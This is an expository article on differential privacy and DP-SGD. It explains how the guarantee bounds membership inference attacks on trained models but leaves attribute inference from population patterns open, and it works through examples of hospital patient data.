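# Differential privacy against membership inference and attribute inference: what DP-SGD protects and what it leaves exposed

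## Differential privacy, DP-SGD and the two attacks

Differential privacy (DP) means that the distribution of a randomised algorithm's outputs changes little when one record in its input changes. Researchers first devised it for publishing statistics about confidential databases. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people when their information appears in a dataset. In machine learning, the algorithm is usually the training procedure and the output is the trained model. The common way to make training differentially private is DP-SGD.

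Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records to predict who will be readmitted within a month. In membership inference, someone with access to the model tries to find out whether the record of Alice, a former patient, was in the training data. In attribute inference, they use the model and whatever else they know about Alice to try to work out something about her, such as whether she has diabetes. DP limits what the model reveals as a result of training on Alice's record, but not what it reveals about patients in general. If patients of Alice's age, weight and prescriptions mostly have diabetes, a model trained without her record can learn that pattern just as well.

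### The guarantee

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, the paper that gave DP-SGD its standard form, use this definition. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here M is the whole training procedure. D might be the hospital's data with Alice's record, and D′ the same data without it. S can be any set of outcomes an attacker cares about, such as all the models that give Alice a readmission risk above 80%. The probabilities come only from the training procedure's random choices, so the definition assumes nothing about how the data are distributed. Either dataset can be on the left of the inequality, so Alice's record cannot make any outcome much more or much less likely.

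The privacy budget, ε, sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. Ignoring δ, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), people running ordinary database queries typically choose an ε below 1, while deep learning practitioners usually accept values up to 10.

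δ is a small allowance for outcomes in which the ε limit may fail. How bad a failure can be depends on the algorithm. Take one that picks a single patient at random out of n and publishes that patient's file in full. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, and it is plainly a disaster for somebody every time it runs. This is why Abadi and colleagues want δ to be smaller than one over the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues distinguish such catastrophic failures from graceful ones, where the stated ε does not quite hold but a somewhat larger one does, and they note that the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD fails gracefully.

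What a DP guarantee means depends on how two datasets may differ in "one record". Abadi and colleagues use add/remove adjacency, where one dataset contains a single entry that the other lacks. Under substitute adjacency, the datasets have the same size, but one record in the first is replaced in the second. The replacement could be Alice's own record with the diabetes field flipped. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define DP by changing the value of one entry, so an ε in their paper and an ε in Abadi's give different guarantees. Most software libraries calculate ε under add/remove adjacency, as Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Membership*, and that matters when the goal is to protect an attribute.

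One person may also have several records. Research often assumes that each user contributes one data point, but *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is frequently false in large datasets. If the hospital stores one record per admission and Alice was admitted six times, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record weakens to ε = 6 for all her records together, by the rule for groups of records that Pradhan and colleagues cite. The factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to about 400, and her δ is more than 200 times the stated one. User-level DP fixes this by treating all of one patient's data as a single record, but it may need a different training mechanism.

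### Later processing, outside knowledge and repeated use

Once the hospital has trained the model, no one can weaken the guarantee without going back to the original records. They can compress the model, publish its parameters or query it a million times without changing ε. This property is called immunity to post-processing. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, describe it as future-proof protection, because it doesn't depend on predicting future attacks.

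Outside knowledge does not weaken the differential privacy guarantee either. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) promise data subjects that taking part will not affect them, "no matter what other studies, data sets, or information sources, are available". This promise covers only the effect of taking part, not the effect of what the study finds. In their example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurance premiums go up. The study has affected him, but his premiums would have gone up even if he had not taken part.

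Repeated use of the same records, however, does weaken privacy. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, hires a 26th, and updates the average to $505,000. Anyone can now work out that the new employee earns $630,000, though each announcement looked harmless. DP at least makes this loss measurable. In *SoK*, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) state the basic rule that privacy budgets add up. If the hospital trains a readmission model at ε = 2 and a mortality model at ε = 3 on the same patients, the two together satisfy ε = 5, and the δ values add up too. This rule overestimates the loss when there are many uses, and training a neural network involves thousands.

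### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model in small steps. Each step takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction of change in the parameters θ that would most increase the model's error on the batch), and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. Abadi and colleagues control each record's influence during training rather than adding noise to the finished parameters, because there is generally no useful tight estimate of how far those parameters depend on the training data, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

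Say the hospital has N = 100,000 records and wants batches of about L = 1,000. Each record enters the batch independently with probability q = L/N, here 1%. For every record i in the batch the algorithm computes a separate gradient g_i, then clips it to a maximum length C:

ḡ_i = g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖ / C)

With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.4 passes through untouched, and one of length 5 shrinks to length 1 but keeps its direction. The algorithm then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise and divides by the intended batch size:

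g̃ = (1/L) · (Σ ḡ_i + noise), where the noise has standard deviation σC in every coordinate

Finally, it updates the model with θ ← θ − η·g̃, where η is the learning rate, and starts again with a new batch. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on verifying private training on older graphics processors, still describes essentially the same clipping, noise and update steps.

The noise is sufficient because clipping ensures that adding or removing Alice's record moves the sum by at most C, whatever the record contains. The same limit applies to a patient with a very unusual history, whose record would otherwise have had a large effect on the model. The noise multiplier σ sets the noise as a multiple of C, so changing C alone does not change the privacy guarantee. Engineers often clip gradients in non-private training too, but they can do it after averaging, when one extreme record may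 already have dominated the average. DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient before averaging, which makes it slower.

The random sampling also helps. In the example, Alice's record is missing from about 99 steps in 100, and an observer does not know which ones, so each step reveals less about her than it would with noise alone. But the proof requires truly random sampling. Abadi and colleagues assumed independent draws in their analysis, but say that in practice they shuffled the data and split it into groups for efficiency. A stated ε could refer to either method, so it is worth checking which. Other parts of the pipeline can also break the guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues list tokenizers, batch normalisation layers and the tuning of training settings among those that developers must adjust or account for.

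*Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains that applying the noisy gradient to the model is post-processing and adds no privacy loss, because the noisy gradient is already differentially private. All the privacy loss comes from computing the gradient, and the algorithm incurs it at every step.

### Privacy accountants

A privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss from all the training steps and gives the ε and δ of the whole run. For a run of 10,000 steps with a 1% sampling rate, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues got ε ≈ 9.34 from the best general theorem available to them and ε ≈ 1.26 from their own method, the moments accountant. The training and the noise are identical in both cases, but the tighter proof lowers the guaranteed factor e^ε from around 11,000 to about 3.5.

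The moments accountant tracks the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much more likely a given training outcome is on D than on D′. Since the outcome is random, so is the loss. Older methods kept only an (ε, δ) pair for each step, which discards most of the information about the loss, and then combined the pairs. The moments accountant instead bounds the loss's moments (averages of its exponential at different scales) at each step, adds the logarithms of these bounds across steps, and converts the total into an ε for the chosen δ. For suitable settings, ε then grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

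The 2025 survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* describes two successors to this method, one that extends it to other kinds of noise and another based on the central limit theorem. Pradhan and colleagues report that industry and academia have adopted numerical accountants, which work directly with the privacy loss distribution and give tighter bounds. An ε computed in 2016 may therefore not be comparable to one computed in 2026, even for the same σ, and both are upper bounds on the leakage rather than measurements of it.

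### The membership game

Researchers define both attacks as games, an approach borrowed from cryptography. A challenger trains the model and holds a secret, and the attacker receives certain information and tries to guess the secret. The versions by Yeom and colleagues are the usual reference. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) later organized the many variants.

In the membership game, the challenger draws n training records from a population, trains a model on them and flips a fair coin. The challenger then picks a record from the training data if the coin lands heads, or draws a fresh one from the same population if it lands tails. The attacker sees the complete record, including the diabetes field, has access to the model, and knows n and the population's statistics. The attacker wins by correctly guessing how the coin landed.

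Blind guessing is right half the time, so Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as twice the success rate minus one. An attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2. Yeom and colleagues deliberately draw the fresh record from the whole population, even though it may happen to be a training record, so that the record alone makes neither answer more likely and any advantage has to come from the model. If half the population had exactly the same record and the challenger excluded training members from the tails draw, an attacker who saw that common record could safely answer "member" without looking at the model.

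A simple membership inference attack checks how well the model predicts a record's known outcome. Models tend to do better on the data they trained on, so a small error suggests that the record was in the training data. For a classifier whose predictions are scored as right or wrong, Yeom and colleagues prove that the attack's advantage equals the model's average error on fresh records minus its average error on training records.

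### The attribute game

The attribute game begins with the same training, coin flip and choice of record, but the attacker sees only part of the record. They might see Alice's age, weight, prescriptions and whether she was readmitted, with the diabetes field blank. They win by filling in that field correctly and don't have to guess how the coin landed.

Yeom and colleagues analyse an attack that others had earlier used to infer patients' genotypes, in which the attacker tries every possible value. The attacker runs the model once with "diabetes" and once with "no diabetes", checks which prediction is closer to Alice's actual outcome, and weighs that against how common diabetes is.

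Scoring this game is harder. If one patient in ten has diabetes, an attacker who always answers "no" is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing from the model. The coin therefore decides whether the attacker gets a training record or a fresh one, and Yeom and colleagues subtract the success rate on fresh records from the success rate on training records. The same attack can count as a success or a failure depending on the baseline used.

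In either game, the attacker may have black-box or white-box access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker sends inputs and sees outputs, as with a model behind a web service, which may return confidence scores or only the top answer. With white-box access, the attacker also sees the parameters and internal activations, as when the hospital installs the model on devices it does not control. Salem and colleagues note that an attacker who copies a model through its web service has in effect moved from black-box to white-box access. The DP-SGD guarantee covers both kinds of access. Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training method, sees all the parameters, and may even control every training record except the target's.

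### Two kinds of secret

Suppose the hospital now deletes Alice's record and retrains the model from scratch. The correct answer to the membership question changes from yes to no, because it depends on which records were used in training. The attribute question is about Alice herself, and its correct answer stays the same because retraining a model doesn't change whether she has diabetes.

DP limits how much the outputs of a run that includes her record can differ from those of a run that leaves it out. Membership inference means telling these two runs apart, so DP also limits how well anyone can do it. For attribute inference, DP limits how much her record can add to the attacker's chances, but not how good those chances were without it.

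Membership in the training data can itself reveal a sensitive attribute. Salem and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on patients with an infectious disease, where learning that someone's record was in the training data shows that they were infected. In that case, limiting membership inference also protects their infection status, at least from being inferred through membership. Most datasets include people with and without the condition, so membership reveals little about who has it.

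A correct attribute guess can come from the model leaking its training data or from ordinary correlations between the attributes. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) observes that earlier attribute inference results did not show which was responsible. Yeom and colleagues attribute success from correlations to patterns that already existed in the population, and leave it out of their measure. Salem and colleagues treat it as an open question whether inferring things about people outside the training data is a privacy risk, and suggest that model owners who worry about the wider population use a different game.

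## How the guarantee limits membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether the hospital trained its model on D, which includes Alice's record, or on D′, which does not. The best possible performance on this test limits how well any attack can do.

An attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the chance that the attacker answers "member" when the record was in the training data, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the chance of that answer when the record was not. The attacker's advantage in the membership game is TPR − FPR.

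### From the definition to a maximum advantage

Whatever its inner workings, an attack on Alice's record answers "member" for some models and "not a member" for the rest. Let S be the set of models that get the answer "member". Then the TPR is Pr(M(D) ∈ S) and the FPR is Pr(M(D′) ∈ S), so the definition of DP turns directly into a limit on the attack:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The definition covers every set S, so this limit covers every attack. It also holds with the two datasets swapped. Applying it that way round to the models outside S, where the attacker answers "not a member", gives a second inequality:

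1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, add the two together. Since the advantage is TPR − FPR, the sum is 1 + advantage ≤ e^ε · (1 − advantage) + 2δ, which rearranges to

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the attacker's true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most 1.718 / 3.718, or 0.462. If half the records are members, the attacker is right at most 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

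To do that well, though, the attacker has to wrongly flag about 27% of the non-members. An attacker who wrongly flags fewer people will also find far fewer members. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR can be at most 0.27%. If this attacker tests 100,000 patients who were in the training data and 100,000 who were not, they will wrongly flag about 100 people and correctly flag at most about 270. Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, argue that limiting attacks at low false positive rates is essential, because an attack with poor average accuracy may still identify a few people with near certainty. The value of δ also matters most at these low rates, because an attacker who never wrongly flags anyone can still identify members with probability up to δ.

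The attacker may also have reason to suspect that Alice is in the data before seeing the model. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the limit for this case. When δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the odds that she is a member by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts at 50% can reach 73.1%, one who starts at 1% can reach 2.7%, and one who starts at 90% can reach 96%. The last attacker is nearly sure that Alice is a member, mostly because of what they already knew.

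The earlier bound by Yeom and colleagues was e^ε − 1, which is 1.72 at ε = 1. Advantage cannot exceed 1, so this bound is useless for any ε above about 0.69. Their proof uses only the second of the two inequalities. With δ = 0, subtracting 1 − TPR from both sides gives an advantage of at most (e^ε − 1)(1 − TPR), and they then replace 1 − TPR with its largest possible value, 1. That value requires a TPR of 0, and an attacker who never identifies a member has no advantage, so no attack comes close to the bound. Humphries and colleagues also compare their bound with one that Erlingsson and colleagues published in 2019, which is 0.63 at ε = 1. *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as Humphries and colleagues to limit the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability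 of any set of outputs.

Applying the formula to DP-SGD requires knowing which adjacency the stated ε uses. Comparing a dataset that has Alice's record with one that lacks it corresponds to add/remove adjacency. But the training set in the membership game always has n records, so if Alice's is absent, someone else's replaces it, and the guarantee must use substitute adjacency. Humphries and colleagues write that DP-SGD provides the substitute version, but Abadi and colleagues defined theirs by add/remove. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an add/remove guarantee of ε = 1 only ensures ε = 2 for a replacement. The maximum advantage then rises from 0.46 to 0.76.

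### The full trade-off curve

A single pair of ε and δ can make an algorithm look much less private than it is. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe the protection with a whole curve instead, which they call a trade-off function. If P is the distribution of models without Alice's record and Q is the distribution with it, the curve gives the smallest share of members that an attacker must miss for each false positive rate α:

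T(P, Q)(α) = the lowest possible value of 1 − TPR among attacks with FPR ≤ α

If the model reveals nothing, the curve is the straight line 1 − α, which anyone can achieve by guessing. The lower the curve falls, the easier the attack. An algorithm satisfies f-DP if its curve never drops below a chosen function f, for any pair of neighbouring datasets. Ordinary (ε, δ)-DP is the special case

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^−ε·(1 − δ − α)}

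The two sloping parts of this function come from the two inequalities derived above. They meet where the attacker's advantage is largest, which at ε = 1 is at a 27% FPR and a 73% TPR.

Gaussian DP uses a smooth curve with one parameter, μ:

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula describes an attacker who receives one number and has to say whether it came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. Telling whether Alice is in the data must be at least as hard. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically non-private, since at μ = 3 an attacker can keep both kinds of error down to 7%.

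This curve suits DP-SGD because it describes Gaussian noise exactly. For a single step that uses every record, clipping limits Alice's effect to C and the noise has standard deviation σC, so μ = 1/σ. Dong and colleagues also prove a central limit theorem for privacy. Under suitable conditions, the combined curve of many small private steps approaches a Gaussian one, whatever noise each step used. According to *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), f-DP allows a tight analysis of DP-SGD as a whole.

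A full trade-off curve can give much tighter limits on membership inference than a single (ε, δ) pair. Developers could truthfully report a training run with μ = 1 as ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 0.00001, using the conversion formula of Dong and colleagues. From that pair alone, a reader would calculate a maximum advantage of about 0.98 and a maximum TPR of about 8% at an FPR of 0.1%. The full curve lowers these limits to 0.38 and 1.8%. An ε of 4.4 therefore doesn't show that the model is easy to attack, and it is worth asking the developers for the curve.

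Leemann and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks reached these theoretical limits, but the attackers had powers that few real ones have. DP's guarantee covers every possible dataset, so the experimenters could choose an empty dataset and add a single extreme record. Leemann and colleagues also prove that even SGD without added noise gives some protection against membership inference if the attacker has no control over the data and the records come from an ordinary population.

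For some tasks, though, any algorithm that resists membership inference must have roughly as much error as a DP algorithm. In *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) study algorithms that publish the averages of d attributes across n people, where d is larger than n and the data follow a normal distribution. A DP algorithm with strong privacy settings can publish these averages with a typical error of about √d/n standard deviations per attribute. Gaucher and colleagues prove that any algorithm much more accurate than this allows an attack that identifies at least one member and flags a non-member with probability at most 1/(2n). The attacker, who must know the true population averages, subtracts them from the published averages and from the target's record, then checks whether the two sets of differences point in the same direction.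 The attack works however the algorithm computes its answer, so small changes to the algorithm won't stop it.

### Why independence matters

The two worlds in the test differ only in Alice's record, as if the attacker knew the other 99,999 records. Real attackers seldom know that much, though they may know what patients are generally like.

If the hospital draws its records independently from one population, this knowledge does not help the attacker. Patients with diabetes, for example, are just as common in the training data as among new draws from that population, so knowing that Alice has diabetes does not suggest that she is a member. The model is the attacker's only evidence of her membership, and DP limits how much the model can depend on her record.

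Independence also matters when an attacker doesn't know the other records and has to average over everything they might be. Humphries and colleagues show that, when records are independent, Alice's presence doesn't change the probability of any set of other records. The averages with and without Alice therefore give each set the same weight. For each set, the two datasets differ by one record, so the probability of any given output differs by a factor of at most e^ε. The averages therefore differ by at most that factor too. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they analyse an informed attacker, who knows every record except the target's. With independent records, a limit on that attacker also applies to attackers who know less.

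### When training records are related

Humphries and colleagues drop this assumption. They imagine a city with K hospitals, each with a somewhat different mix of patients. One hospital, picked at random, trains a model on its own patients, and the non-members all come from the other hospitals. The attacker knows the patient mix at every hospital but not which one trained the model. They can still do no better than guess without the model, but may be able to use it to work out which hospital it came from, and then whether Alice looks like one of that hospital's patients.

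DP does not prevent an attacker from inferring which hospital's data trained the model, because swapping one hospital for another changes all n records at once. In the extreme case where each hospital's patients all have identical records, the definition only limits the ratio of any output's probabilities under the two hospitals' datasets to e^(nε). With thousands of patients, that bound is too loose to offer meaningful protection.

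To see how much this matters in practice, Humphries and colleagues trained small neural networks with a DP training algorithm on several real datasets. They used existing attacks not designed to exploit relationships between records. As a control, they shuffled the members and non-members together, split them again at random and repeated the attacks.

The largest effect came from an artificial split, in which the researchers used a clustering algorithm to divide US census records into two dissimilar groups, trained on one and took the non-members from the other. At ε = 1 and above, the attacks came close to a perfect advantage of 1, far above the formula's limit of 0.46 for independent records at ε = 1. In another test, a model trained with ε = 0.01 on women only was about as vulnerable as a model trained without DP on equal numbers of men and women. The non-members in both cases were half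 men and half women, and the researchers had deleted the gender field.

The more natural splits also helped the attacks, but by different amounts. With heart disease records from four institutions, the attacks did much better when all the members came from one institution than after shuffling. However, these datasets have only 123 to 303 patients each, and even the shuffled results slightly exceeded the theoretical limit. Humphries and colleagues suggest that this is because their members and non-members were always different people, whereas the game allows the same record to be drawn twice. With 10,000 Texas patients from one health region and 10,000 from elsewhere, the increase was more modest. A split by period could have a similar effect, since a change in treatment or record-keeping might be enough to separate members who all entered hospital in 2024 from non-members who all entered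 in 2026.

Humphries and colleagues stress that none of this means DP is "broken or flawed". The inequality in the definition holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, however closely their records are related, but a limit on membership advantage does not follow from it here. If the chosen hospital had left out Alice's record and kept everyone else's, the probability of any outcome would have changed by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from δ. The extra advantage comes from what the other patients' records reveal about the hospital's population.

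The gender experiment supports this explanation. The models were about as accurate on new people with the same gender mix as on the people in their training data, especially at low ε. The main attack flags records where the model's error is small, so it would probably have flagged many of those new people too. It was mostly detecting the kind of person in the training data rather than the individuals.

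*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found a similar confusion in language models trained without DP. An attack set to wrongly flag 1% of news articles flagged 99.7% of articles that were absent from the training data but had a near-duplicate there, such as another outlet's version of the same story. Removing the closest duplicates and retraining did not solve the problem. DP would still limit how well anyone could detect one exact article while its near-duplicates stayed in the data. Detecting whether a whole family of k related records was in the data is easier, and the guarantee against that weakens to kε.

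It may not matter to Alice how an attacker works out that she was a member. If her hospital is known to train on all its patients, identifying it as the one that trained the model reveals her membership. The claim that ε = 1 keeps every membership attack below 73% accuracy holds if the non-members come from the same population as the members, the records are independent and the ε is for substitute adjacency. If the non-members come from another hospital or another year, the guarantee limits only what Alice's own record adds to the attack.

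## Why the guarantee leaves attribute values open to inference

Suppose an attacker initially believes that Alice has a 10% chance of having diabetes and, after studying the hospital's readmission model, raises that to 80%. DP limits only the part of this rise that comes from including Alice's record in the training data. If the attacker would have reached 79% from a model trained without it, her record contributed one percentage point, and the other 69 came from patterns among the other patients.

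In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) explain the privacy guarantees of the 2020 US census. They count an unwanted inference about a person as a privacy breach only if the use of that person's own record caused it. For example, a large American study of smoking and cancer that ended in 1972 cannot have breached the privacy of a smoker born after that, even though insurers can use its findings to raise that smoker's premiums.

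### The guarantee in terms of beliefs

The definition of DP concerns the probabilities of outputs and does not mention what anyone believes. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, restate it for an attacker who reasons by Bayes' rule. The attacker starts with a belief b, which assigns a probability to every dataset x that the hospital might hold. This belief can draw on anything the attacker knows, such as medical research, gossip about Alice or the records of her relatives. When the algorithm M produces an output t, the attacker's new belief is

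b₀(x | t) = Pr(M(x) = t) · b(x) / Σ_z Pr(M(z) = t) · b(z)

where the sum runs over all possible datasets z. Now imagine that the hospital had replaced Alice's record with a fixed default value before running the algorithm. Write x₋ᵢ for the dataset x after this replacement. An attacker who saw the same output t, and knew about the replacement, would instead believe

bᵢ(x | t) = Pr(M(x₋ᵢ) = t) · b(x) / Σ_z Pr(M(z₋ᵢ) = t) · b(z)

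Kasiviswanathan and Smith say a privacy breach has occurred when b₀ and bᵢ are far apart. DP with δ = 0 prevents this. For every dataset x, Pr(M(x) = t) and Pr(M(x₋ᵢ) = t) differ by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is defined for substitute adjacency. The fraction's numerator and denominator can each change by at most that factor, so the attacker's belief in any dataset changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The same limit applies to the odds of any statement about Alice. At ε = 0.1, an attacker who would have put her chance of diabetes at 80% without her record would put it between 77% and 83% with it.

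This result holds for every starting belief b, including one in which the records are related. It therefore covers the attacker from the previous section who works out which of several hospitals trained the model. That attacker can identify the hospital whether or not Alice's record is in the training data, so the discovery affects both beliefs.

The result is weaker when δ is above zero, as it always is for DP-SGD. Kasiviswanathan and Smith then require δ to be below about ε²/n. For 100,000 records and ε = 0.1, their exact condition is δ below 9 × 10⁻⁸, about a hundred times stricter than the usual limit of 1/n. Kifer and colleagues note that the known results of this kind cover only values of ε below a quarter, and they derive new ones for two other versions of DP.

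None of these results limits the difference between b, the attacker's belief before the release, and b₀, the belief after it.

### Why no useful release can promise more

A limit on that difference would be a more natural promise. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. Dwork and Smith (2009) write in *Differential Privacy for Statistics* that the researchers who later developed DP began with a similar goal, without knowing of Dalenius's paper, but could not prove that any method achieved it.

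Dwork and Naor (2010) show why with an example in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. Suppose a person's exact height is sensitive, and an attacker knows only that a woman named Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker can infer little about her height until someone publishes the average heights of women by nationality, and can then calculate it exactly. This works even if Terry Gross is not in the database.

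In the general argument, any useful release can disclose a secret to an attacker who has the right side information. Suppose that nobody outside a hospital knows whether its readmission rate is above 15%, and that both answers seem equally likely. Someone who knows the hospital's data gives the attacker a note saying only whether the statements "the rate is above 15%" and "Alice has diabetes" have the same answer. Because both answers about the rate seem equally likely, the note alone does not change the attacker's view of Alice. Once the hospital publishes the rate, the attacker can combine it with the note to work out whether she has diabetes.

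Dwork and Naor extend this to secrets of any length. They treat what people can learn from the release as a string of answers, w, which must be hard to guess in advance. From w and a random seed, they extract a shorter string, r, that looks completely random to anyone who doesn't know w. The attacker's note contains the seed and the secret encrypted with r. Anyone who also has the release can recompute r and decrypt the secret, but the note alone looks like random digits. This works even if noise makes the answers approximate, because Dwork and Naor use a fuzzy extractor, which recovers the same r from any string close enough to w.

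The proof applies to any release that is useful in this sense, and Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption achieves a very similar goal because only the intended reader has the key. The intended reader of a published statistic or model may also be the attacker, so the release cannot inform one without informing the other.

Dwork and Naor admit that their attacker is "arguably contrived", since few people receive notes like this. Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, replaces the odd fact about Terry Gross with the ordinary assumption that her height is related to her age, sex and ethnicity much as it is for other people in the survey. The attacker can observe those three attributes and learn the relationship from the release.

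DP avoids the impossibility result by limiting only the disclosure risk that the person's own record adds, so, as Dwork and Naor write, "a bad disclosure can still occur".

### When a before-and-after limit does hold

DP does limit how much a release can change some attackers' beliefs. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, give the example of employees who answer yes or no when asked whether their manager supports them. The manager receives noisy totals and already knows that every employee but one will answer yes. If the manager initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the remaining employee will answer no, then at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 the totals can only move that to between 48% and 52%. This manager is an informed attacker who already knows every other answer, so any change in belief has to come from the remaining one.

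An attacker who knows less may face a similar limit, provided that they already know the population's statistics and treat each record as an independent draw from it. The other patients' records then contain no clues about Alice. *Prior-itizing Privacy* (2023) works out the limit under assumptions of this kind. For an attacker who is certain that Alice is in the data, and who initially gives her a probability q of having the condition, it simplifies to

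belief after / belief before ≤ 1 / (q + e^(−2ε) · (1 − q))

At ε = 0.1, a belief of 50% can rise to at most 55%, and a belief of 10% to at most 12%. The formula contains 2ε because ε here is defined for add/remove adjacency, and changing Alice's record from one value to another takes one removal and one addition.

The limit assumes that the attacker already knows the population's statistics, and it fails when they don't. Suppose an attacker thinks that either 10% or 90% of patients like Alice carry some condition, and considers the two equally likely. Their starting belief that Alice is a carrier is then 50%. Even if the hospital drew its patients independently, the records are related from this attacker's perspective, because each carrier among the other patients makes the 90% figure more likely and so raises the chance that Alice is a carrier. If the release shows that the true figure is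 90%, the attacker's belief about Alice goes from 50% to 90%, far beyond the 55% that the formula allows, even though the DP algorithm has worked correctly.

Most people who use a trained model can learn something from it, which is usually why the hospital trained it. Independence can also fail for medical reasons. Kazan and colleagues mention contagious diseases, where one person's infection makes another's more likely, even to an attacker who knows exactly how common the disease is.

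Recent theoretical results still depend on these conditions. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026) models the contest between a data publisher and an attacker, and finds that DP limits the attacker's success only under strong assumptions. According to *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026), nobody had previously established limits on the posterior-to-prior ratio for substitute adjacency with δ above zero. The paper's new limits apply to beliefs about whether a person is in the data, so they concern membership rather than attributes.

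### A subgroup of 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's patients share Alice's age band, sex and district, and 900 of them, including Alice, carry the condition. The hospital publishes the numbers of carriers and non-carriers in this subgroup after adding Laplace noise, centered at zero with scale 1/ε, to each count. Each patient contributes one to exactly one of the counts, so the two noisy counts together satisfy DP with the stated ε and δ = 0 under add/remove adjacency.

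Dwork and Smith give the standard deviation of this noise as √2/ε, regardless of the number of records. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 patients. The hospital might publish 911 carriers and 92 non-carriers.

First take an informed attacker who wants to know whether Alice's record is in the data. This attacker knows the other 999 records and knows that Alice is a carrier, so the true number of carriers must be 900 if she is in and 899 if she is out. The best strategy is to answer "in" whenever the published number is above 899.5. If she is in, this answer is correct unless the noise is below −0.5, which gives a success rate of

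1 − ½ · e^(−ε/2) = 1 − ½ · e^(−0.05) ≈ 52.4%

The rate is the same if her record is not in the training data. So even an attacker who has 999 records does little better than random guessing.

Now take an attacker who knows none of the records, but knows Alice's age, sex and district and wants to know whether she carries the condition. This attacker divides the published number of carriers by the sum of the two published counts. The noise in the two counts gives the result a standard deviation of

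(14.1 / 1,000) · √(0.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.013

so the attacker knows the share of carriers to within about 1.3 percentage points. It is plainly close to 90%, and guessing "carrier" for anyone in the subgroup is right about 90% of the time.

If Alice had refused to let the hospital use her record, the true share would have been 899 out of 999, or 0.8999 instead of 0.9000. The attacker would have made the same guess about her with the same confidence. The guess would also work on her neighbour Bob, who has never been to this hospital, if people in the district who don't go there are as likely to have the condition as those who do.

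The informed attacker has already seen that 899 of the other 999 patients are carriers, and would have put Alice's chance at 90% before the hospital published anything. They therefore learn almost nothing from this pattern. So a limit on how much publication changes an attacker's belief can hold for the attacker who knows the most and fail for one who starts with almost no knowledge.

A smaller ε does little to prevent attribute inference. At ε = 0.01, the noise is ten times larger and the informed attacker's success at membership inference falls to 50.2%. But the published count of carriers would still exceed the count of non-carriers in more than 99.9% of releases, so an attacker who guesses the status with the larger count would still be right about 90% of the time.

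### The same release for 20 patients

If the subgroup shrinks to 20 patients, of whom 18 are carriers, and everything else stays the same, noise with a standard deviation of 14 is added to counts of 18 and 2. The hospital might publish 7 carriers and 15 non-carriers, or 31 and −9. At ε = 0.1, nobody could tell from these numbers whether the true share is 90% or 60%, and in about 18% of releases the non-carriers appear to outnumber the carriers.

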